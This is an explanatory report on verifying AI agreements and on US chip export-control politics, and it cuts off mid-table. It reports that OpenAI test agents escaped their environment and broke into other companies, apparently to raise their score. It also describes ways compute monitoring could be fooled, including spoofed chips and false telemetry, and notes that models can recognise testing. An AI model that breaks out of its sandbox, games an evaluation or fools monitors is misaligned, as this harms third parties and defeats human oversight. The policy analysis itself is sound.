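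Slow connections make the location check less precise, but a device impersonating the chip can defeat it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, which would let another device answer in its place. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and in small tests they recognised up to 100% of chips this way. A chip that doesn't answer could be in a forbidden country, broken or switched off, so officials would have to visit to find out.

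*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated such checks as highly feasible and estimated that they would take two to four years to develop. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a simpler tool already in use, reports which chips a customer has and where they are. It covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called proposed US tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

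### Other controls built into chips

Confidential computing is one technology that could show what a chip is doing, which a location check cannot. It encrypts data while the chip is working on it and produces proof of what software the chip is running. For example, a developer could show inspectors that it had run an agreed safety test without giving them the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's version as the most relevant because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. But the paper reported in April 2026 that existing versions did not support work spread over several chips. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips, so the technology needs more development before an agreement could depend on it.

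Chips also have counters that record their power draw, memory use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) found that readings taken once a second can distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell as low as 43% for some disguised training, according to Kimpson. The method also depends on genuine readings, and an operator who controls the software can supply false ones. Chipmakers would have to protect the counters, sign the data sent to inspectors and ensure that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. These protections do not yet exist in a form that an agreement could rely on.

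The strictest control is an operating licence, which a chip would have to confirm was valid before it could work. A regulator could stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence, whereas location checks alone would not let officials disable a smuggled chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, plans to propose a licensing rule of this kind in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia says it wants no "kill switches" in its chips, although Shavit notes that it once used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. That precedent shows that a chipmaker can restrict its products through firmware, but not that the restriction would hold against a government with time and physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that H100s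 seem to have some protection against users who reinstall older firmware, but that this protection is probably not secure enough and new chips may be necessary.

A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip to check its work and enforce the rules. Both sides could examine the design before trusting it. Baker and colleagues think some external devices of this kind could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

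### Research that needs few chips

All the methods for finding large training runs face the same objection. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, and researchers can find them through many small experiments, an agreement that counts large runs will miss that progress.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes this objection seriously. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a draft treaty to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations in total. The run in the example above used a hundred thousand times as many operations. Scher knows of no method that could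 reliably find every group of chips that small.

But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model. Scher also cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret research group could therefore discover a lot with a few chips, but it would need many more to learn which discoveries worked at scale and to build a frontier model with them. How much a shortage of compute slows AI research overall is still disputed. A limit on large training runs would probably slow the use of new algorithms more than their discovery, so a country that later broke the agreement could use years of accumulated ideas.

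For this reason Scher would restrict some research directly, and he lists 28 measures that could help to check compliance. Secret researchers would still want access to large data centres, so in one of the most useful measures, inspectors, or software acting for them, would review the code of training runs on monitored chips for methods that were not known before the agreement. This would miss research that stayed on hidden chips, but it would make the results much harder to use. Outside testers could also look for models that had improved more than their declared compute and methods could explain. Such tests can only justify further investigation, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

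The rest of Scher's list depends more on people. He thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers plausibly matter to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Auditors could work full-time inside the labs, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and AI tools could search their code for banned work. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

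These measures would intrude on researchers far more than a power meter does. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A compute limit gives both sides a number to check, but these measures require someone to decide which research is forbidden, and Scher leaves that question open.

Measures that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblowing, would be much less useful if AI systems took over the research, since a model can't be interviewed in the same way and is unlikely to report the lab that runs it. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference, the running of trained models, including models that a lab uses only internally. Baker and colleagues point out that examining public products would miss internal use entirely. Scher suggests software that scans models' inputs and outputs for signs of banned research. It would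 have to cover nearly every relevant group of chips, because inference needs far fewer chips than training.

Inspectors would also need to know that the records of this work were complete. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right information can often reproduce a model's calculations exactly. Small rounding differences between chips had forced auditors to accept approximate matches, which left room to hide other work. Cankaya's method can reproduce the results of one type of Nvidia chip on another, so the auditor does not need identical hardware. But it can only check work on chips the auditor knows about.

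*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that proof of compliance matters more between countries than within one, where a regulator can rely more on its legal powers. It gives the largest role in an international agreement to measures such as chips that certify which model they ran, signed records of the actions that models take through other software, and certified test results.

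Some of these tools would be useful before any treaty. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, calls for embedded auditors and for reports on how much research AI systems do. It also calls on governments to develop verification tools in advance. While AI research still needs both scarce experts and chips, inspectors can detect a secret project through either. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research alone, a secret project will need only compute, and he already considers hidden data centres the hardest problem to solve.

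## 2025 to mid-2026: Nvidia and Anthropic disagree over chip rules

Inspectors could more easily find hidden data centres if governments tracked chips from the factory. No international agreement required this in 2025, but the United States already had export controls on AI chips, and these led to the first open quarrel between a supplier and a frontier lab. Nvidia wanted to sell more freely abroad, while Anthropic wanted stricter limits, especially on sales that could reach China. Export controls regulate sellers, so Anthropic was mostly asking for rules that would cost Nvidia money and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

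### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Its earlier rules had focused on China and a few other countries, and Chinese buyers had evaded them by buying through third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains how the new rule divided the world into three tiers.

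The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost without restriction. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under strict controls. All other countries were in the middle tier, including close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025).

A buyer in the middle tier could import 26.9 million units of total processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A company that wanted more could apply for a special authorisation and, if it met security standards, buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. The bureau set these limits a generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Cloud companies from the top tier could build data centres in the middle tier, but had to keep at least 75%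 of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and less than 7% in any one country outside them. Together these limits would have kept the largest training runs in the United States and its closest allies.

The rule would also have required developers to get a licence before sending the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to countries outside the top tier, and officials would normally have refused. Open-weight models were exempt.

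Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Ned Finkle, its vice-president of government affairs, complained in a statement that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. He argued that the rule would not improve security, because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, and that it would make American companies less competitive. The 1,700-chip exemption addresses part of this, since few buyers of ordinary computers would come near that limit. But it did not help a Polish or Israeli company that wanted to build a large data centre.

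Microsoft and Oracle also lobbied against the rule, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune put China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 17%, but Nvidia had more than that at stake because the new limits applied mainly to countries where it could still sell its best chips. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called the rule unworkable but said that US industry did not oppose stronger export controls on this technology.

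In March 2025 Anthropic was already urging the Trump administration to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, as Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported. It also wanted countries hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips to sign anti-smuggling agreements. The administration started requiring licences for the H20 in April, but announced in July that it would grant them.

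Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (30 April 2025) but asked for changes. It wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centres to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. It also wanted to lower the 1,700-chip limit on exempt purchases, worth roughly $40 million, because smugglers could make many purchases just below it. Finally, it asked for more enforcement funding.

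Anthropic's economic argument was that chips improve quickly, so a country stuck with old ones falls further behind every year. It predicted that by 2027 such a country could pay ten times as much to train a model. If computing power doubles every two years, as Anthropic assumed, a tenfold gap would take more than six and a half years to open, so the prediction looks too high. For a country stuck with chips from late 2022, when the main controls on China began, the gap would be about sixfold by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips and better Chinese ones would narrow it further.

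Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models had come close to the best American ones. It said that DeepSeek needed two to four times as much power for similar results and had openly named chip restrictions as its main constraint. This is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, but also that a lab could remain competitive despite them. Anthropic attributed DeepSeek's competitiveness to its use of chips bought before the controls took effect.

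The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both reasons resemble the industry's, but the administration was reversing many of Biden's policies, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. The bureau promised a replacement and, on the same day, warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

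### Smuggling and the leaders' criticism of each other

In the same post in April, Anthropic called smuggling a major threat, citing processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump and others packed alongside live lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reports Nvidia's reply that American firms should concentrate on innovation and stop telling such stories about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics". Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any one company's interest and that the use of shell companies and smuggling was well documented.

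Nvidia had a point about the examples, since hiding chips under clothing could not supply a frontier training run, but it was wrong if it meant that smuggling was rare. Huang said at about this time that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this claim with a Financial Times investigation, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which also supports Anthropic's position.

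At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. On the Big Technology podcast in late July, Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the accusation an outrageous lie. He said he wanted companies to compete on safety so that the others would copy whichever did best.

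Each man accused the other's company of presenting its commercial interest as a principle. Both companies did have a commercial interest, since limits on Chinese labs help Anthropic and open markets help Nvidia, but this is only a reason to check their claims more carefully.

### The Chip Security Act

Two days after the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would help officials find out where chips went. The Diffusion Rule would instead have limited how many chips a country could buy. Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, was among the bill's original sponsors, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* lists supporters as far apart politically as Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley.

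The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same technology. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

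The bill's deadlines grew longer and its requirements more flexible as it advanced. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026, would add a revised version to the annual defence bill. The revised version would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, and a year to issue a final rule. Exporters would then have to secure AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

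This term covers more than technology inside the chip. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips. An American cloud company could certify that it still had all of its chips if it controlled their operation, repair and disposal. The owner could also use a delay-based location check like the one described earlier, or another method the department accepted. Large American cloud companies could therefore comply without changing their chips, while an unfamiliar company in a country with a lot of smuggling might face stricter checks.

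The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require a report whenever a check failed or someone tampered with the mechanism. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to manufacturers such as TSMC that make chips other companies have designed. They would also do little to find chips already smuggled into China, because the requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip.

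After the first rule, the department would review the mechanisms every year for several years and could require stronger ones. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, but only if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, ran against national security and also left a large supply of foreign chips unaddressed. The waiver would let the department act on Nvidia's warning about foreign competitors, but the department would have to support that warning with figures.

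The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators were preparing to add it and two other bills to their defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

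Support grew again in November 2026, after reports that US officials suspected a woman close to Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. She was a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers. China called the allegation unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on Congress. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

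In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package with minimal changes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and the president signs it in December 2026, the rule will be due in December 2027.

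### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia made its fullest argument against controls built into chips in August 2025, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* by David Reber, its chief security officer. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged backdoors, hidden ways of getting into a chip without its owner's permission. Reber was responding both to that allegation and to Americans who wanted a way to disable misused chips.

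Reber first argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not bring down a whole system. Anyone who gained control of a kill switch could turn off the chip despite the owner's other protections. Nvidia's chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so the damage could go well beyond AI.

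He argues that attackers would find and use the weakness. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys, and researchers soon discovered flaws that made tampering possible.

Finally, Reber says that such controls would destroy trust in American technology. He does not say that customers would buy foreign chips, but Dally had told the Senate in 2023 that they would if they could not get American ones. Adding Dally's claim turns the security argument into an economic one, in which a control meant to keep China behind would help Chinese chipmakers.

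A strong objection to a kill switch is that an attacker who stole its keys could shut down thousands of chips at once. Customers already run a similar risk when they install firmware signed by Nvidia, because a thief with Nvidia's signing key could send them a harmful version. But they can usually choose when to install an update, whereas a kill switch would work without their consent.

The Clipper Chip is weaker evidence, because one bad design does not prove that every design will fail. It does suggest that the government should let outside researchers attack any proposed mechanism before requiring it.

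Both objections are weaker against location checks, which do not need remote shutdown. The chip only has to sign a reply so that a server can measure the delay. An attacker who broke the check might fake a chip's location or discover where it was, but could not use the check to turn the chip off. Like any firmware, the extra firmware could contain bugs, which is a reason to keep it small and test it well. Officials would still have to investigate a missing chip themselves.

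Reber anticipates a comparison with "find my phone" and replies that phone owners control such features and can leave them off. A compulsory location check fits neither of his categories, because it can run in ordinary software but the owner is not allowed to refuse it. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was requiring some of its foreign cloud customers to install location-tracking software, so it no longer treated the owner's free choice as essential.

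The argument about trust applies to location checks because it depends on what buyers believe. China's regulator summoned Nvidia even though, by the company's account, its chips contained no backdoors. A buyer who already distrusts American chips may not care whether an American tracking requirement includes a shutdown command.

Nvidia could also fear that location checks would lead to stronger controls. Under the June text, nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or location checks that need new hardware. But this is not quite a ban on either, and the later reviews would consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, already plans to propose operating licences that could stop a chip from working. Congress could address this concern by explicitly forbidding remote shutdown in the same law while keeping location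 checks.

### The GAIN AI Act and sales of the H200

The next dispute was over who should get scarce chips first. The GAIN AI Act, by Republican Senator Jim Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to countries such as China. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a company seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to cause one. It would also have had to certify that foreign buyers would not get better prices or terms, or use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' own countries.

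The Senate included the measure in its defence bill on 9 October 2025. Supporters argued that every chip sold abroad was one an American company could not use. Opponents doubted there was a domestic shortage and warned that buyers would turn to Chinese technology.

Large suppliers took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Ten months earlier Microsoft had lobbied against the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited where it could build data centres. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, would have given it priority over Chinese buyers for chips. Cloud companies buy chips as well as sell computing power, so suppliers had no single position on export controls.

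Nvidia led the lobbying against the measure, with help from the White House, according to Eastland. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reported. This is a clearer case of Nvidia's influence than the end of the Diffusion Rule, because the Senate had already approved the measure, but the White House's help makes it impossible to say whether Nvidia could have won alone.

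The day after negotiators published that bill, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is one generation behind the Blackwell chips, which Trump still did not want China to have. The licensing policy change described earlier followed on 15 January 2026 and also covered AMD's MI325X, according to The Lobby News' *S. 4456*. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which in its current form would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months.

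Amodei responded later in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, calling the sales a big mistake and comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison reflects how dangerous he expects AI to become. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous as soon as it arrives, a chip can run a hospital's software or train a model that carries out cyberattacks, and the seller may never learn which.

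Official statements show that H200 sales took place but not how many chips China received. On its November 2026 earnings call, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland reports that Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. This was about 2% of its total revenue, compared with the 17% that Fortune reported in January 2025.

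Anthropic's figures in 2025 put the price of an H100 at about $23,500, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 of them. The H200 is a newer version with more memory and probably costs more, so Nvidia is unlikely to have shipped more than 100,000 H200s in that quarter, and it may have shipped very few. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than six times that upper limit.

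### Whether controls preserve a lead or strengthen Huawei

Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want the United States to stay ahead, but they make opposite predictions about the effects of export controls. Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its controls, and its lead gives it the best chance of persuading China to cooperate on safety. In the other, the loopholes remain open, and Chinese companies have used American computing power to catch up with or overtake the United States.

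In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying chips to authoritarian countries would give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Without that lead, a lab that slowed down would risk falling behind China.

Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that demand would remain in markets Nvidia left, and that Huawei was already building AI data centres in other countries. He predicted that sales to customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia would pay for better Huawei chips, and that engineers would write software for those chips, making them more attractive to other customers. He expected the United States to eventually lose both its market and its influence over how other countries use AI.

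The distribution of computing power supports Anthropic's position. By Miailhe's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. Export controls are probably not the only cause, since American companies also spend heavily on data centres. But Chinese buyers would have had little reason to smuggle so many Nvidia chips if Huawei could already supply what they needed.

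A large lead in computing power has not produced an equally large lead in models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that Chinese labs make up for their lack of compute partly through distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He said this kept them "right on our heels". Chip controls cannot stop a lab from copying another model's answers, so even perfect enforcement might preserve a smaller lead than Anthropic hopes.

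Huawei's growth gives some support to Huang's argument. The company now makes AI chips without TSMC, and US officials took its Ascend chips seriously enough to warn against them in May 2025. But even counting its sales in China, Huawei had only a small share of the world's AI chips that year, so it could not yet have replaced Nvidia in many other countries. Nvidia's revenue has also kept growing while China's share of it has fallen, so lost sales there have not left it short of money for research.

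Looser controls would probably not win back the Chinese market either. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had instructions not to let H200s into the country, just as Washington began to allow their export. The Chinese government wants its own chip industry and would probably support Huawei whatever the United States did. American controls may still speed up that industry's growth by removing Huawei's strongest competitor.

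Both predictions could come true, because controls could slow Chinese labs for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry after that. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, as Amodei does, will care most about the early lead, while those who expect slower change will worry more about a strong Huawei in the 2030s. The evidence to 2026 fits a short-term setback for Chinese labs better than a rapid takeover of the market by Huawei, but it comes too early to test Huang's long-term prediction.

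The argument that export controls give labs more time for safety work assumes that American labs would use a lead over China that way. The controls don't require any of them to slow down, and they also compete with each other. OpenAI could use the lead to work more carefully or to get ahead of Anthropic.

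## July 2026: two letters to Washington, from lab employees and from Nvidia

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create a way for all frontier labs to slow down together, in case they need to. Four days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations had written to Washington asking it not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google soon signed Nvidia's letter, although more than 500 of their employees signed the 28 July letter.

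### The weeks before the letters

On 4 June Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic also became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The Trump administration was already intervening in individual releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The order to Anthropic restricted access by nationality. According to The Next Web, this was impractical to enforce on a shared cloud service, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

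In July, OpenAI agents being tested in a closed environment escaped and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, apparently to get a better score. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

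The same month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). News reports then suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's letter responded to that possible ban, while the employees were more concerned about models not yet released.

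### The employees' argument

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is two short paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signatories start from the labs' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Lab employees can judge this better than outsiders. Seventy of the first signatories added comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied, along with the list of names, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that progress is much faster as a result.

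Joseph did not know whether or where this would level off, so his account does not show that an intelligence explosion is coming. The labs also benefit when customers and investors believe their models are powerful, so outsiders have reason to want independent evidence. An anonymous Anthropic employee complained that many politicians still think the reported capabilities might be marketing.

The signatories then warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. According to Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, one reason is that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. The breach of Hugging Face supports this warning, because OpenAI lost control of models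 while testing their hacking abilities. However, AI systems that speed up research in general could also speed up safety research, and control might then keep up. The signatories do not discuss this possibility, but they claim only a real risk of losing control.

Their third claim is that no company or country will slow down alone, because each is under intense pressure to compete. OpenAI had just paused some of its training, so this pressure does not prevent every pause. But a lab can recover from a short pause much more easily than from a year-long one while its rivals keep training. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, pointed out that antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids many agreements between competitors, so even labs that wanted to slow down together might need the government's help.

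Finally, the signatories say that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, which is the easiest of their claims to support. Most of the verification methods described earlier are still proposals or small experiments, and no institution has the authority to decide when every lab should slow down. The administration showed in June that it could take one American company's models out of use, but that power did not let it limit what labs in other countries trained, or even what Anthropic did internally.

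If all four claims are correct, governments have good reason to start building the tools now. Even a government that put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10% could want to be prepared, since international agreements and inspection systems take years to set up. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, made this point in her comment, saying that deliberate pacing may never be necessary but that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

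The argument also depends on labs and governments using the extra time well, an assumption the signatories leave mostly unstated. They mention using it to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on ways to supervise AI systems, wrote that time would help researchers develop better oversight methods. But a slower pace could also leave a lab with more money and staff for building products, and the statement would not prevent that.

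### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any lab to pause or slow down now, and it does not propose a compute threshold, a regulator, a deadline or a budget, or say who would decide when to use the tools. It refers to competition between countries but does not name China.

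The request covers only "automated AI development", in which AI systems help to build other AI systems, so a hospital's diagnostic model or an ordinary chatbot would presumably fall outside it. But it isn't clear how governments would separate this work from other uses of AI, since the same model can write both accounting software and code for a training run. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that the idea of pacing the frontier needed much more clarity.

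The request went further than the 2023 extinction statement, which contained no request, but not as far as that year's pause letter, which few people at frontier labs signed. So many senior people probably signed this time because they could support building the means to slow down later even if they thought slowing down now would be a mistake.

### Who signed, and how far they agree

The list had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total later rose to 1,386, according to an updated copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. Those who signed after the first day included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence.

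Only about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask based on LinkedIn staff numbers and reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi. The Google DeepMind figure may be too high, because some of Google's signatories work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business. The statement had been public for less than a day, so these figures are weak evidence of what the other employees thought. A larger share of the best-known researchers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

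Business Standard included Nvidia among the companies whose employees had signed. But no one on the list of 28 July, including the anonymous signatories, gives Nvidia as their employer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also leaves Nvidia out. An Nvidia employee could have signed later, but Business Standard was reporting on the first 1,100 or so names. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply computing power, had employees on the list. The statement was for people at frontier AI companies, so Nvidia's absence is weak evidence of what its researchers believe.

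The signatories disagree about how urgent the problem is. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. That is probably true of most signatories, but clearly not all.

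They also disagreed about who should build the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing them voluntarily before the government became involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and asked for immediate binding regulation.

Several signatories worried about the tools themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form they should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to a sudden one during a crisis. Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that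 many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI.

Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if the rules covered only public models, labs might keep their most advanced systems private and let a select few use them without independent scrutiny. This would be a serious flaw in any scheme based on model releases, because a lab can use a model for AI research without ever releasing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop the tools with the government, other labs and the open-source community. Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. The statement was therefore partly the work of a company that would have to obey any resulting rules, not just a protest by its staff.

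Google did not endorse it. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that the company told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on 28 July that presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

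### A simple model of the race

Schulman supported the statement because it would help create "common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. A two-player game shows why this could help but is probably not enough.

Suppose two labs must each choose to pace or race. The invented scores below show how good each result is for each lab.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
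|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

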